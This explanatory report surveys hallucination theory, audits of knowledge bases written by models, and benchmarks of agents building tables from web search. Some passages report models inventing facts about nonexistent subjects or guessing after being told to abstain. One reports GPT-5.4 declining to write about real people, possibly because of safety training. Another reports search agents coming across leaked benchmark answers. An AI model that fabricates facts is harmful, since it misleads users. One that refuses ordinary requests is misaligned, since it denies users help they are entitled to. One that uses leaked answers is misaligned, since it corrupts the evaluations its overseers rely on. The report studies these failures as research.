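The theory starts from a simpler question: how often must a model make false statements even if its training text contains no errors? Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved a lower limit for certain facts. They imagine a training text made up of n documents, each with at most one fact, all of them true. The facts are arbitrary, meaning that knowing some of them doesn't help to work out the others. The argument then has three steps:

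1. Pick a random statement from the training text. The rest of the text also contains its fact unless the text states that fact only once. So if 20% of the statements give a fact that appears nowhere else, about 20% of new statements from the same source should give facts that the text doesn't contain. This is known as the Good–Turing estimate.
2. A calibrated model is one whose probabilities match real frequencies. If 20% of new statements give unseen facts, the model has to give unseen statements a total probability of about 20%. If it gave them none, it would be overestimating everything it had seen.
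3. The model can't tell which unseen statements are true. If false ones greatly outnumber true ones, nearly all of the 20% goes to false statements.

With some further assumptions, the following holds with a probability of at least 99%:

Hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts ÷ number of possible false statements) − 7/√n

The "share of facts seen once" is the number of facts that appear exactly once divided by n.

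In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) extended this result to models that answer questions and can respond "I don't know". They turned a language model into a classifier that accepts an answer as valid if the model assigns it more than a certain probability, and showed that the model's error rate is at least about twice the classifier's. If the training text does not include a person's birthday, the classifier can do no better than a 50% error rate, so the model's own answers about that birthday are almost always wrong.

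### If 20% of birthdays appear once

Suppose a training text contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays. It gives 20 million people's birthdays once each, and another 4 million people's 20 times each. The share of facts seen once is 20 million ÷ 100 million, or 20%. Each person has 364 possible wrong birthdays. The theorem of Kalai and colleagues then gives:

Error rate ≥ 0.20 − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − miscalibration

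where N is the number of statements. For 100 million statements, this is 0.200 − 0.005 − 0.015, or about 18%, for a perfectly calibrated model. For one million statements in the same proportions, the third term grows to 0.118 and the guaranteed minimum falls to about 8%.

The 20% is a share of statements, not of people. In this example, 20 million of the 24 million people, or 83%, appear only once. If 20% of the people appeared once and everyone else appeared 20 times, the share of statements would be 1.2%.

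The error rate is also based on the assumption that users ask about people as often as the training text mentions them, so famous people count for more. A table with one row per person gives obscure people the same weight as famous ones, so its error rate could be much higher.

The theorem guarantees errors about people whose birthdays the text never gives. A model with a perfect memory would correctly give the birthdays of all 20 million people who appear once. The facts seen once serve only to estimate how often a question will be about someone whose birthday is missing from the text.

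The theorem does not explain why BLOOM often fails on facts with ten relevant documents. Kalai and Vempala write that there is no statistical reason for a model to make errors on facts that usually appear more than once in its training data, such as the titles of published articles. Models have still often invented article titles, so those errors must have another cause.

### Which facts are arbitrary?

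The theory fits birthdays closely because they are arbitrary, but it doesn't cover arithmetic, where a model can learn the rule. Many table cells fall between these two cases. A model can often guess a nationality from a name, and can calculate population density from population and area. A stadium's exact capacity is arbitrary, although its rough size is not. The bound is therefore most relevant to exact numbers and full dates, and much less relevant if the scoring accepts any value within 10%.

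False answers must also far outnumber true ones, which they don't in a yes-or-no column. Even birthdays don't meet this condition in the original bound by Kalai and Vempala. Its third term subtracts 300 ÷ 364, or 82 percentage points, so a 20% share of facts seen once would guarantee nothing. The later theorem subtracts only 2 ÷ 364, so the birthday example works there.

The original bound also assumes that, given the training text, every unseen statement is equally likely to turn up. *Innovation* (2026) points out that without this assumption, the bound's error term grows with the amount of training text until the bound no longer guarantees any errors.

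### What calibration requires

In the later theorem, miscalibration is the difference between the share of the model's outputs that it gives a probability above some threshold and the share of real text that it gives a probability above the same threshold. If the shares differ, the model could predict its training text better by scaling those probabilities up or down. Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, rewards such improvements, so Kalai and colleagues expect the difference to be small when pretraining ends.

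This is a reasonable argument for models that have only been pretrained, but most people use models that have been trained further. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. The theorem subtracts miscalibration from the minimum error rate it guarantees, so that minimum is lower for a less calibrated model. Losing some calibration may even be desirable, because it can make a model more truthful.

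Calibration as Kalai and Vempala define it is also hard to measure, because it depends on the total probability of all the ways to word a fact, and there can be very many. They acknowledge that this total may be infeasible to calculate and that made-up data may be easier to test.

### How models learn and lose facts

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, used made-up data of this kind to study learning rather than to test the bound. They trained small models on biographies of invented people, each with six attributes, such as a birth date, a university and an employer. No attribute could be inferred from the others, and the researchers tested the models on new wordings.

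The models learned in three phases. They first quickly learned which values are common overall, such as which universities appear most often. They then made almost no progress for a long time before learning which value belongs to which person. The length of the middle phase was almost proportional to the number of people. During that phase, a model can fill in a table with entirely plausible values without having learned anything about the people in it.

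During the middle phase, the models were learning to attend to the person's name when predicting an attribute. The phase disappeared when the researchers gave a new model the attention patterns of a fully trained one. It was also shorter when some people appeared much more often than others. Well-documented people thus help a model learn to recall facts in general, but they take up training time that it needs to learn about everyone else.

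These experiments may explain why models get facts wrong even when the training text contains them. A model may need to read about a person several times before it links the attributes to the name. But the models were small and the biographies artificial, so the number of repetitions needed may be very different for real training text.

Storage space is another possible limit. Li cites research estimating that a model can store roughly 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. Li estimates that a founding year takes about 9 bits, since it could be any of some 500 years. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with a billion parameters could hold about 220 million founding years if it stored nothing else. The real number would be far lower, because the model also has to store the names and its knowledge of language, and the 2-bit figure assumes ideal training. Still, the estimate suggests that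 small models fail on obscure facts partly because training didn't repeat them enough, not only because they ran out of space.

*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) lists several other possible causes. Rare facts have little influence on the weights, and later updates may overwrite them. Tokenizers split unusual names into many pieces. Later training may make models too cautious to answer, and some methods of choosing the next token exclude unlikely ones. The last two can't be the whole explanation, because Kandpal and colleagues found lower accuracy on rare facts even in models that had no such training, and they always took the most probable token. The relative importance of the other causes is unclear.

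Developers can't easily fix the problem by training a finished model on the missing facts. When Zucchet and colleagues trained a model further on biographies of new invented people, it lost much of what it had learned about the old ones within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in some of the old biographies helped only partly.

### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues show that hallucination is not inevitable by giving examples of models that never make a false statement. One always answers "I don't know", and another looks up a fixed list of questions in a database and declines all others. The bound does not rule out these models because they are badly calibrated. They decline to answer far more often than such responses appear in the training text.

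Models often guess even when users ask them not to. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

They blame this partly on the way researchers grade models. If a correct answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn none, any guess with some chance of being right is worth making. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability p then has an expected score of p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is above zero only if p exceeds t.

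| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at 30% confidence | At 60% | At 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 1 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 75% | 3 | −1.8 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 90% | 9 | −6.0 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

Since "I don't know" always scores zero, the model should answer only where the expected score is positive. (The paper gives the penalty for 75% as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

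The mathematics is clearly right, but it doesn't show how much benchmarks influence the way developers train models. Li's results suggest that developers have a good deal of freedom. When GPT-4.1 didn't answer correctly in the three most obscure tiers, it gave a wrong answer 98% to 99% of the time instead of declining. The smallest GPT-5 models did so only 3% to 4% of the time. Most benchmarks still rewarded guessing when OpenAI released the GPT-5 models, so benchmarks can't have been the deciding factor in how it trained them.

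To decline at the right times, a model also needs some signal that it hasn't learned the answer. Zucchet and colleagues found such a signal in their small models. As soon as the models began to learn facts about people in the training text, they also began to give overconfident wrong answers about people who weren't in it, but with less confidence than for people who were. A developer could use this difference to train a model to leave doubtful cells empty, though a score like WikiTabGen's would give no credit for those cells.

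## Audits of knowledge bases and fact lists that models write freely

In most of the tests described so far, researchers ask a model for particular facts. They can instead ask it for every fact it can recall about a subject and check a sample. The model can then leave out facts it can't recall, so its answer about an obscure subject may be shorter rather than less accurate. This happens with some models but not others. The audits also show how much reported accuracy can depend on the checking method.

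### How a model writes a knowledge base

Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, introduced the method behind most of these audits. It produces a knowledge base called GPTKB, a database of facts in the form of triples. The method has four steps:

1. Ask the model for all the facts it knows about one subject, as triples. The researchers started with Vannevar Bush, an American engineer.
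2. Have the model sort the objects of those triples into named things, such as MIT, and plain values, such as dates.
3. Add every named thing that has not come up before to a queue of new subjects.
4. Ask about each subject in the queue in the same way, and repeat.

The researchers reached MIT in one step from Bush, Alan Turing in two and Kyoto in three. The prompt suggests 50 to 100 facts for very popular subjects and 5 or 10 for less popular ones, and asks for an empty list if the model has no knowledge of the subject. GPT-4o-mini returned no facts for half of the 5.8 million subjects and a total of 101 million triples for the rest.

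Questions chosen in advance test only the facts that somebody thought to ask about. Letting a model list facts freely avoids this limitation, but it also makes high accuracy easier to reach, and therefore less impressive, because the model chooses which facts to give. If a test asks for a person's birth date, the model has to answer or abstain, whereas in a free list it can leave out the date and give the person's occupation instead.

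A free list also contains only part of what a model could have written. When Hu and colleagues repeated the request for Vannevar Bush 100 times, most of the answers fell into two groups, one averaging 21 triples and the other 38. *GPTKB Studio* (Giordano, Hu and Razniewski, 2026) describes a tool for building such knowledge bases and treats the tool's output as a lower bound on what a model knows. In one of its examples, Gemma 4 26B wrote 63,900 facts about San Francisco in Spanish and 51,200 in English.

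### Why GPTKB's accuracy rose from 75% to over 90%

Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated the process with GPT-4.1 in *GPTKB v1.5*. Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026) used GPT-5.1 for the latest version, described in *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*.

| | GPTKB | GPTKB v1.5 | GPTKB 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.1 |
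| Triples | 101 million | 100 million | 38.4 million |
| Entities | 2.9 million | 6.1 million | 1.6 million |
| Cost of model calls | $3,500 | $14,136 | $6,992 |
| True (automatic judge) | 31% | 75.5% | 92.8% |
| False (automatic judge) | 7% | 19.5% | 0.5% |
| True (human judge) | not reported | 75% | 94.5% |

GPT-4.1's false rate is nearly three times GPT-4o-mini's, although GPT-4.1 is a much stronger model. This is probably because the judge labelled 61% of GPT-4o-mini's triples "plausible" but only 5% of GPT-4.1's. Comparing the versions directly can therefore mislead, and between v1.5 and 2.0 the model, the method and the judging all changed.

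GPTKB v1.5 identifies entities by name, so it puts facts about the city of Munich and the film *Munich* in the same entry. The main change in method is that GPTKB 2.0 gives each entity its own number and a one-sentence description. The prompt that asks for facts includes this description, and whenever a name comes up again, the model decides which existing entry it belongs to, if any. GPTKB 2.0 lists 30 members of the eurozone, which has 21. It would list 365 if names alone identified entities.

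This can explain only part of the improvement. In *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*, Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025) audited v1.5 by checking triples by hand until they had 50 they could not confirm. In 32 of these, the object was wrong, usually because the model had picked something related. For example, it put William McKinley in the wrong congressional district of Ohio. In nine others, the subject was ambiguous, very obscure or non-existent. In the last nine, the relation made little sense, probably because the software had merged relations with similar names. Even if the new method had fixed all 18 cases in the last two groups, the share of true triples would have risen only from 75.5% to about 84%.

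The judging method made a larger difference. The automatic judge in GPTKB 2.0 writes its own web searches and reads a description of the subject that GPT-5.1 wrote. *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) reports that without the description, the share of triples rated true fell from 92.8% to 80.0% and the share rated false rose from 0.5% to 7.7%. In the test most similar to the older procedure, Llama 4 Scout judged the triples using fixed searches and no descriptions. It rated 79.9% true and 19.9% false, close to the 75.5% and 19.5% for GPTKB v1.5. When humans judged 200 GPT-5.1 triples without descriptions, they rated 83.5% true, compared with 75% of 100 triples from v1.5.

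When measured on similar terms, accuracy rose by roughly 4 to 9 percentage points instead of 17 to 20, and part of that rise could be chance because humans judged only small samples. GPTKB 2.0 also covers better-documented entities, since about 63% of them are in Wikidata, compared with 43% in v1.5.

The lower figures are probably too low. GPTKB 2.0 contains 309 entities called "Faculty of Law", and a judge can't check a fact about one of them without knowing which university it belongs to. A description can help identify the entity, but it can also mislead the judge if GPT-5.1 invented it and then wrote facts to match it. The real accuracy is likely between 80% and 93%.

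### Numbers and reversed facts in GPTKB v1.5

Ghosh and colleagues also compared subject areas. The judge rated 75.7% of triples about locations true, compared with 68.9% in business and 67.5% in sports, where the researchers say facts are more numeric and change more often. This fits other evidence that numbers are difficult for models, but it is weak evidence by itself because the areas differ in many other ways. With at most a few hundred triples in each area, a gap of eight points could also easily be due to chance.

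Marriage holds in both directions, so the knowledge base should list each person as the other's spouse, but it does so for only 16% of spouse facts. When the researchers asked GPT-4.1 for the missing half of 100 one-sided facts, it named the right person in 9% of cases, gave no answer in 13% and named someone else in the rest. The accuracy of a table cell may therefore depend on which spouse is in the key column.

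### Claims that no source settles

*LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026) had models write encyclopedia articles instead of triples, because triples are short and often ambiguous. GPT-5-mini wrote about a million articles from memory, also starting with Vannevar Bush, and the links in each article supplied the next subjects. GPT-4.1 nano checked articles by picking out up to ten separate claims from each and comparing them with Wikipedia's article on the subject.

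In a random sample of 1,000 subjects, 567 had a Wikipedia article. Wikipedia supported 68.4% of the claims about those 567 subjects and contradicted 1.2%. The other 30.5% were unverifiable because the articles neither supported nor contradicted them. The researchers contrast the 68.4% with scores above 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. This comparison means little, because a model can guess on MMLU and none of the exam's answers are unverifiable.

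An unverifiable claim may well be true, since any encyclopedia article leaves out most of what is true of its subject. *LLMPEDIA* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026), a guide to the project's website, gives the example of an article about a yearly conference on computational linguistics. Wikipedia supported four of the article's ten claims and left six unverified. A search of other websites then confirmed five of those six.

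But an unverifiable claim may also be an invention that no source happens to contradict. To refute a false birthplace for a little-known person, a source usually has to give the real one, and for many people no such source exists. If the judge's other verdicts are right, between 1.2% and 31.7% of the claims are false. The range widens as the subjects get further from the starting point, where they also tend to be more obscure:

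| Links from Vannevar Bush | Articles checked | Supported | Contradicted | Unverifiable | Possible range of false claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 184 | 84.6% | 1.1% | 14.4% | 1–16% |
| 3 | 168 | 80.3% | 0.6% | 19.1% | 1–20% |
| 4 | 134 | 72.6% | 1.4% | 26.0% | 1–27% |
| 5 | 111 | 69.0% | 1.2% | 29.8% | 1–31% |
| 6 | 102 | 56.0% | 1.0% | 43.0% | 1–44% |

Saeed and Razniewski conclude that GPT-5-mini does not make more false claims about these more distant subjects, and that the evidence just doesn't cover what the model knows. A steep rise in false claims would fit the data equally well. In the guide to the website, they write more cautiously that the evidence can't be used to distinguish rare knowledge from plausible invention.

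Checking other websites reduces the problem only a little. Of the 433 subjects in the sample without a Wikipedia article, 311 had usable evidence on a list of 133 reputable sites. That evidence supported 57.6% of the claims about them and contradicted 0.6%. These percentages exclude the other 122 subjects, which are probably the most obscure.

### Precision and recall in BeQu

Unlike these audits, *Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026) measures how much a model leaves out. Giordano and Razniewski tested 20 models on their benchmark, BeQu, in September and October 2026. They used the original GPTKB prompt on 500 subjects, sampled at random from Wikipedia articles that were not too short. For each subject, they collected the Wikipedia article and up to 20 other web documents, from which a program extracted about 110 reference triples. Precision is the share of the model's triples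 that the documents support. Recall is the share of the reference triples that follow from the model's list.

| Model | Facts per subject | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45 | 64.0% | 34.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20 | 84.4% | 26.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13 | 88.7% | 25.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37 | 55.1% | 24.6% |
| Grok 4.3 | 7 | 88.7% | 14.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9 | 77.4% | 12.4% |
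| GPT-5 Nano | 4 | 92.8% | 8.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 16 | 27.6% | 5.6% |

GPT-5 Nano has the highest precision of all 20 models, but it writes only four facts per subject. Gemini 3 Flash has the highest recall, and about a third of its facts lack support. No model exceeds 35% recall or combines high precision with high recall.

Recall of only a third may understate how much documented knowledge the models hold, because many of the reference triples are poor. When the researchers ran these triples through the precision test, as if a model had written them, 91% of those from Wikipedia passed but only 56% of those from the web. They attribute this partly to noisy or off-topic web triples, which a good model wouldn't list. The prompt can also lower recall, since it suggests only five or ten facts for a less popular subject.

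Recall also depends on how often a model answers at all. Claude Opus 4.6 returned nothing for 90 of the 500 subjects at its lowest reasoning effort and for 15 at its highest. Between those settings, its recall rose from 17.2% to 30.6% and its precision fell from 85.3% to 76.9%. The weights were presumably the same at both settings, so the model had stored much of what it left out at low effort. Reasoning effort made little difference for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

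### How reliable is the automatic judge?

BeQu's judge, Gemma 4 26B, agreed with a human on 84 of 100 precision verdicts and 75 of 100 recall verdicts. Judge errors could therefore account for small differences between models, but they are too few to explain the gap between 28% and 93% precision.

The judge is probably too strict more often than too lenient. It rejected about 9% of the triples from Wikipedia and accepted only 2.2% of false triples, which the researchers made by swapping in an object from another subject. These false triples were easy to reject, though, because a birth date taken from a different person is usually wrong by years. The test doesn't show how often the judge would accept a date or figure that is only slightly wrong.

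Limited evidence also lowers measured precision. The 20 web documents contain only about 41% of the information in 200 documents, so a true but minor fact can easily lack support. Across all the models, the documents contradicted 11.5% of the facts and neither supported nor contradicted another 24.2%. The most common contradictions concerned what kind of thing the subject is and where it is, followed by dates such as birthdays (one model gave a Russian athlete's birth year as 1986 instead of 1989). This ranking is based on counts rather than error rates, so these kinds of facts may rank high because models state them most often.

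### Asking for more facts

In another experiment, Giordano and Razniewski changed the number of facts that the prompt suggests. (They left reasoning off in this test and in the next one, so the scores differ from those above.)

| Facts suggested (popular / less popular subjects) | GPT-5.4: facts written | Precision | Recall | DeepSeek V3.2: facts written | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
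| 5–10 / 1 | 11 | 77.7% | 20.7% | 11 | 68.6% | 19.6% |
| 33–66 / 3–7 | 24 | 72.0% | 27.9% | 38 | 55.0% | 28.0% |
| 100–200 / 10–20 | 26 | 71.5% | 27.4% | 56 | 49.4% | 27.2% |

Both models became less precise when the prompt suggested a larger number of facts, but DeepSeek's precision fell much more. When the suggested number tripled from the middle row to the last, GPT-5.4 wrote hardly any more facts, while DeepSeek wrote 18 more per subject without any gain in recall.

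The models probably ran out of facts they could produce reliably, as in the earlier tests of long biographies. Longer lists may also contain more true details that aren't in the 20 documents, so part of the drop in precision may be a measurement flaw. Either way, a user who asks for 100 facts about an obscure subject will probably get many that are hard to confirm.

### Restricting the relations

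The researchers also told models to use only relations from a fixed list, such as one based on Schema.org, a standard vocabulary for web pages. GPT-5.4's precision rose from 70.9% to 83.9%, while its recall fell from about 25% to 11.7%. DeepSeek's precision rose from 56.7% to 75.0%, while its recall fell from about 26% to 12.6%. Most of the change came from the list, because when the prompt named the vocabulary without listing its relations, recall largely recovered and precision fell modestly.

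These results do not establish that a schema makes a model more accurate at any given fact. GPT-5.4 wrote about 8 facts per subject with the list and 25 without it, and a list of common relations favours basic facts that many sources repeat. The model could also skip any relation it had no answer for, whereas people who ask for a table with fixed columns usually expect a value in every cell, including the difficult ones. The lists were only instructions, not enforced by constrained decoding, and 41% of DeepSeek's relations were not on the Schema.org list.

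### Facts about things that do not exist

The researchers also made up 100 subjects, for which the right answer was an empty list. These subjects included the Valdora Strait, the Helios Prize for Digital Arts and an underground railway in Dresden.

| Model | Subjects with invented facts | Total facts | Facts per such subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 22 of 100 | 213 | 10 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 43 of 100 | 1,944 | 45 |
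| Llama 4 Scout | 91 of 100 | 617 | 7 |

All three models had explicit instructions to return nothing if they didn't know the subject. Llama 4 Scout rarely declined, but it wrote only a few facts each time. DeepSeek declined more than half the time but otherwise wrote at great length, so a long, detailed answer from it isn't evidence that the subject exists. Some of the facts may be harmless guesses from the name, such as that the Valdora Strait is a strait.

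In a separate test, GPT-5.4 returned an empty list for 32 of 100 real people, compared with at most 16 of 100 subjects in any other category. The researchers suspect that safety training makes the model less likely to write about people. If so, a missing fact about a person may have little to do with how obscure that person is.

### Missing facts or false ones

To test the effect of popularity, Giordano and Razniewski took 200 BeQu subjects with fewer than 20 facts in Wikidata, 200 with 20 to 49, and 200 with 50 or more.

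| Model | Precision: low, middle, high popularity | Recall: low, middle, high popularity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 75.7%, 74.5%, 79.2% | 24.2%, 28.5%, 38.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 51.2%, 51.0%, 63.0% | 26.4%, 27.7%, 36.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 51.1%, 53.3%, 54.2% | 7.5%, 5.9%, 8.1% |

On less popular topics, GPT-5.4 mainly leaves out more facts. Its recall is 14.5 percentage points lower in the least popular group than in the most popular, but its precision is only 3.5 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance. DeepSeek's recall drops by about 10 points and its precision by about 12, so it both leaves out more facts and writes more that the documents don't support. Llama 4 Scout leaves out nearly everything in all three groups.

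DeepSeek's lower precision on obscure subjects might come from missing evidence, because fewer web pages cover these subjects and more true facts therefore lack support. This seems unlikely to be the main reason, since precision didn't clearly fall for the other two models. DeepSeek's long lists may still be more exposed to the problem, because they probably contain more minor details. Counting only the contradicted facts in each group would help to settle this.

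The other audits fit the same pattern, at least partly. Ghosh and colleagues found that the accuracy of GPTKB v1.5 stayed roughly level from one layer of the search to the next, while the share of its entities that appear in Wikidata fell. But they checked only 100 triples in most layers, so they could have missed a decline of several percentage points. In LLMpedia, contradicted claims stay rare as subjects become more obscure, but many claims can't be verified, so false claims could still become more common.

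These results also help explain why tests with fixed questions find such a strong effect of popularity on accuracy. Those tests usually count a missing answer as a failure, whereas precision in a free list is calculated only from the facts the model writes. Even BeQu's least popular subjects are fairly well documented, since each has a Wikipedia article of at least 2,000 characters and at least ten facts in Wikidata. Its results may not apply to a village or small company about which almost nothing has been written.

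BeQu also doesn't test the same models on filling fixed columns for the same subjects. In a table, a model can't omit a fact without leaving a visible gap, and most benchmarks have rewarded guessing over leaving gaps. GPT-5.4 might therefore fill some cells with false values where it would have left the fact out of a free list.

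## Tables built from documents or web search

A model gets many more of the facts in a table right when it can search the web or read a document instead of relying on memory. Dates and numbers are then no longer the hardest cells to fill, and small models sometimes match much larger ones. But even the best search agents tested in 2026, which got more than 80% of the cells right in large web tables, finished only about a fifth of the tables without an error. The better systems now find most of the rows, so most of their remaining errors are wrong values.

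### One fact or a whole table

Haas and colleagues designed SimpleQA Verified to test memory, so they don't allow search. The best model they tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 55.6%. The same questions should be much easier with search, because the people who wrote them had to supply web pages that support the answer. An agent only has to find one of those pages and copy a name or a number from it. Models remember less popular subjects worst, and Mallen and colleagues found that retrieved text considerably improved answers about them. Kandpal and colleagues found that retrieval made accuracy depend less on how many training documents covered a fact.

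A table may need hundreds of such facts from dozens of pages, and the agent usually doesn't know in advance how many rows there should be.

### How an agent fills a table

WideSearch, Wong and colleagues' benchmark, has 200 tasks based on real user queries, half in English and half in Chinese. A complete answer averages 939 cells for the English tasks and 2,001 for the Chinese tasks. One task asks for every Taylor Swift concert from January 2010 to May 2025, which takes 533 rows. The researchers dropped any task that a model could answer fully from memory. On a sample of tasks, people averaged 2 hours 20 minutes and 44 web pages per task.

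A single agent works through a task as follows:

1. It reads the question and the required columns, and writes a search query.
2. The search tool returns a list of pages with short summaries. The agent can open a page with a second tool, which summarises the relevant parts.
3. The agent keeps searching and reading until it decides that it has enough.
4. It writes the whole table.

Gemini 2.5 Pro made mistakes at several of these steps. For a table of leading universities, it searched for the rankings but never for the required application deadlines and fees. For a table of growth rates in sub-Saharan Africa, it made one broad search, found regional averages and stopped searching. It found a minimum grade on the University of Houston's website and entered it for Harvard. When it found no entrance fee for Everglades National Park in June 2025, it wrote $15, which is an ordinary closed-book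 hallucination despite the model having a search engine.

### Scores since 2025

| System | How counted | Cell F1 | Row F1 | Whole tables correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, one agent (2025) | Average of four runs | 57.9% | 31.7% | 2.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, several agents (2025) | Average of four runs | 62.2% | 38.5% | 3.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, several agents (2025) | Best of four runs | 73.1% | 52.2% | 6.5% |
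| SearchOS-V1 (2026) | Best of three runs | 80.3% | 56.5% | not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August 2026) | 100 of the tasks | 84.0% | not reported | 21% |
| One person working alone | 20 of the tasks | 82.4% | 69.2% | 20% |

Several agents running OpenAI's o3 achieved the best whole-table score at launch, 5.1%. Wong and colleagues reported a best score of 7% in the 2026 conference version of the paper.

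*SearchOS-V1* reports the best of three runs for each task, so the fairest comparison is with the best-of-four score for several Claude agents. That comparison shows a gain of about seven percentage points, while the apparent gain over the single Claude agent is 22 points. Choosing the best run requires the answer key, which a user doesn't have. Wong and colleagues used the most runs, up to 128 per task with Kimi K2. The best attempt at each task averaged a cell F1 of nearly 80%, but even with 128 attempts the model completed fewer than 20% of the tables.

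The GPT-5.6 Sol result comes from *WideSearch search results on OpenRouter* (OpenRouter, 2026). OpenRouter, which gives customers access to many models, tested four models with different search engines. The models could read excerpts from search results but not full pages. On all 200 tasks with a different search engine, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 80.6% by cell and completed 16.5% of the tables.

If errors were independent, a model with 84% accuracy per cell would almost never produce a perfect table with hundreds of cells. A score of 21% therefore means that errors cluster in some tables. The clustering is more extreme for Claude Opus 5, which got 20.2% of the tables entirely right, about as many as GPT-5.6 Sol, but scored only 68.2% by cell. It may have failed completely on some tasks, since a table that the scoring program can't read gets zero.

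Some of the improvement since 2025 may come from leaked answers. *OpenSaC* (2026), which tests agents that search by writing code, left out 33 of 200 WideSearch tasks because its logs showed that the agents had come across the benchmark's answers. OpenRouter also warns that models may have memorised the public questions. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 79.8% by cell with only one search turn, which is surprisingly high for tables that people need dozens of pages to fill in. *Ko-WideSearch* keeps its answers off the public web. Its tables average only 64 cells, excluding keys, but the best of the 20 agents it tested completed only 19% of the tables.

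### Missing rows and wrong cells

Every model that Wong and colleagues tested had lower recall than precision, so they call low recall the main bottleneck. Both missing and wrong cells lower recall. For the single Claude agent, cell precision was 67.4% and recall 55.3%. Judging by the ratio, its tables had about 18% fewer cells than they should have. If it had filled the missing cells as accurately as the others, recall would have risen to about 67%. By this rough estimate, missing cells lowered recall by 12 points and wrong ones by 33.

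In OpenRouter's published example, a model had to list six clinics near Fresno, California, and fill in five columns for each. It found three of the clinics and got 14 of their 15 cells right, missing only one clinic's Saturday opening hours. Precision was 93%, recall was 47% and F1 was 62%.

*Ko-WideSearch* sorts tasks by the first error. Claude Opus 4.7 got the set of rows substantially wrong in 18% of tasks. In another 66% it found essentially the right rows but got at least one cell wrong, and it solved the remaining 16%. Two weaker models, GPT-5.4 nano and DeepSeek-Chat, had the wrong rows in about half of all tasks. As models improve, wrong cells become the more common reason for failure.

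### Does size still matter?

In *Ko-WideSearch*, the number of rows made almost no difference. Averaged over the agents, row F1 was 35.4% for tables with 8 to 15 rows, 31.2% for 16 to 30 rows and 35.0% for more than 30. But the largest table has only 46 rows, and many of the larger tables cover sports seasons, which are easy to list systematically.

WideSearch has much larger tables. Wong and colleagues don't report scores by table size, but answers to the Chinese tasks are on average twice as large as answers to the English ones. The seven single agents averaged 60% precision and 41% recall on the Chinese tasks, and 66% precision and 54% recall on the English ones. If agents stop too soon on large tables, recall should drop more than precision, as it did here. Language could also explain the difference, although the Chinese models Kimi K2, DeepSeek-R1 and Doubao showed the same pattern.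 The Chinese-language web may be harder to search with Bing, which the agents used.

Wider tables lower row scores, as they do in closed-book tests. The easiest tables in *Ko-WideSearch* typically have three columns, one of them the key. The hardest have seven, including two key columns, such as province and election. GPT-5.5's row F1 fell from 58.9% on the easiest tables to 48.1% on the hardest, and GPT-5.4 mini's fell from 42.6% to 18.8%. These falls are smaller than the number of cells per row would predict if errors were independent. A model that gets 59% of rows right with two cells to fill would then get about 27% right with five. Scores for individual cells also fall on the harder tables, so the extra cells per row don't explain the whole drop, but the effect of width on each cell seems modest.

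The number of pages the agent needs may affect accuracy more than the table's width does. GPT-5.5's row F1 was 75.1% when one page contained the whole table and 50.8% when the agent had to combine several. This comparison is unfair because all the single-page tables are in the easiest group, whose tables are narrow. But the published averages imply a score of about 54% for tables in that group that need several pages, which is still 21 points lower than for the single-page tables.

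### Dates and numbers

Dates were among the hardest facts to recall from memory, but they are the easiest cells to fill from the web. *Ko-WideSearch* reports these scores for three agents combined:

| Type of cell | Correct |
|---|---|
| Dates | 58% |
| Names | 56% |
| Numbers | 55% |
| Fixed categories | 51% |
| Free text | 49% |

The differences are small, and scoring may explain part of the order because it favours dates. A year alone matches a full date in that year, while free text has to match closely. A second check by a language model, which accepted different wordings of the same answer, raised row scores by 0.8 to 4.9 points for the nine agents it covered. Even so, the large disadvantage for dates in some closed-book tests does not appear here. This makes sense if the difficulty was remembering exact digits, because an agent can copy a date from a source as easily as a name.

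### Extraction from supplied text

If a user supplies the text, the agent doesn't have to search. Singh and colleagues tested this case in the Structured Output Benchmark, using Wikipedia passages, scanned documents and meeting recordings. They converted the documents and recordings to text first, so the models didn't have to process images or audio.

| Source | Records | Highest share of values correct | Highest share of records fully correct |
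|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia passages | 5,000 | 83.0% | 52.6% |
| Scanned documents | 209 | 67.2% | 13.0% |
| Meeting transcripts | 115 | 23.7% | at most 0.9% |

The researchers attribute the drop on meetings to longer text, which is probably part of the reason, but the sources also differ in other ways. Nearly all the meeting schemas are complex, compared with 61% of the Wikipedia ones. The scoring also treats every list as ordered, so the right items in a different order are marked wrong. When the researchers gave partial credit for overlapping words, the best model's score on meetings rose from 24% to 46%. The benchmark therefore doesn't show the effect of length alone.

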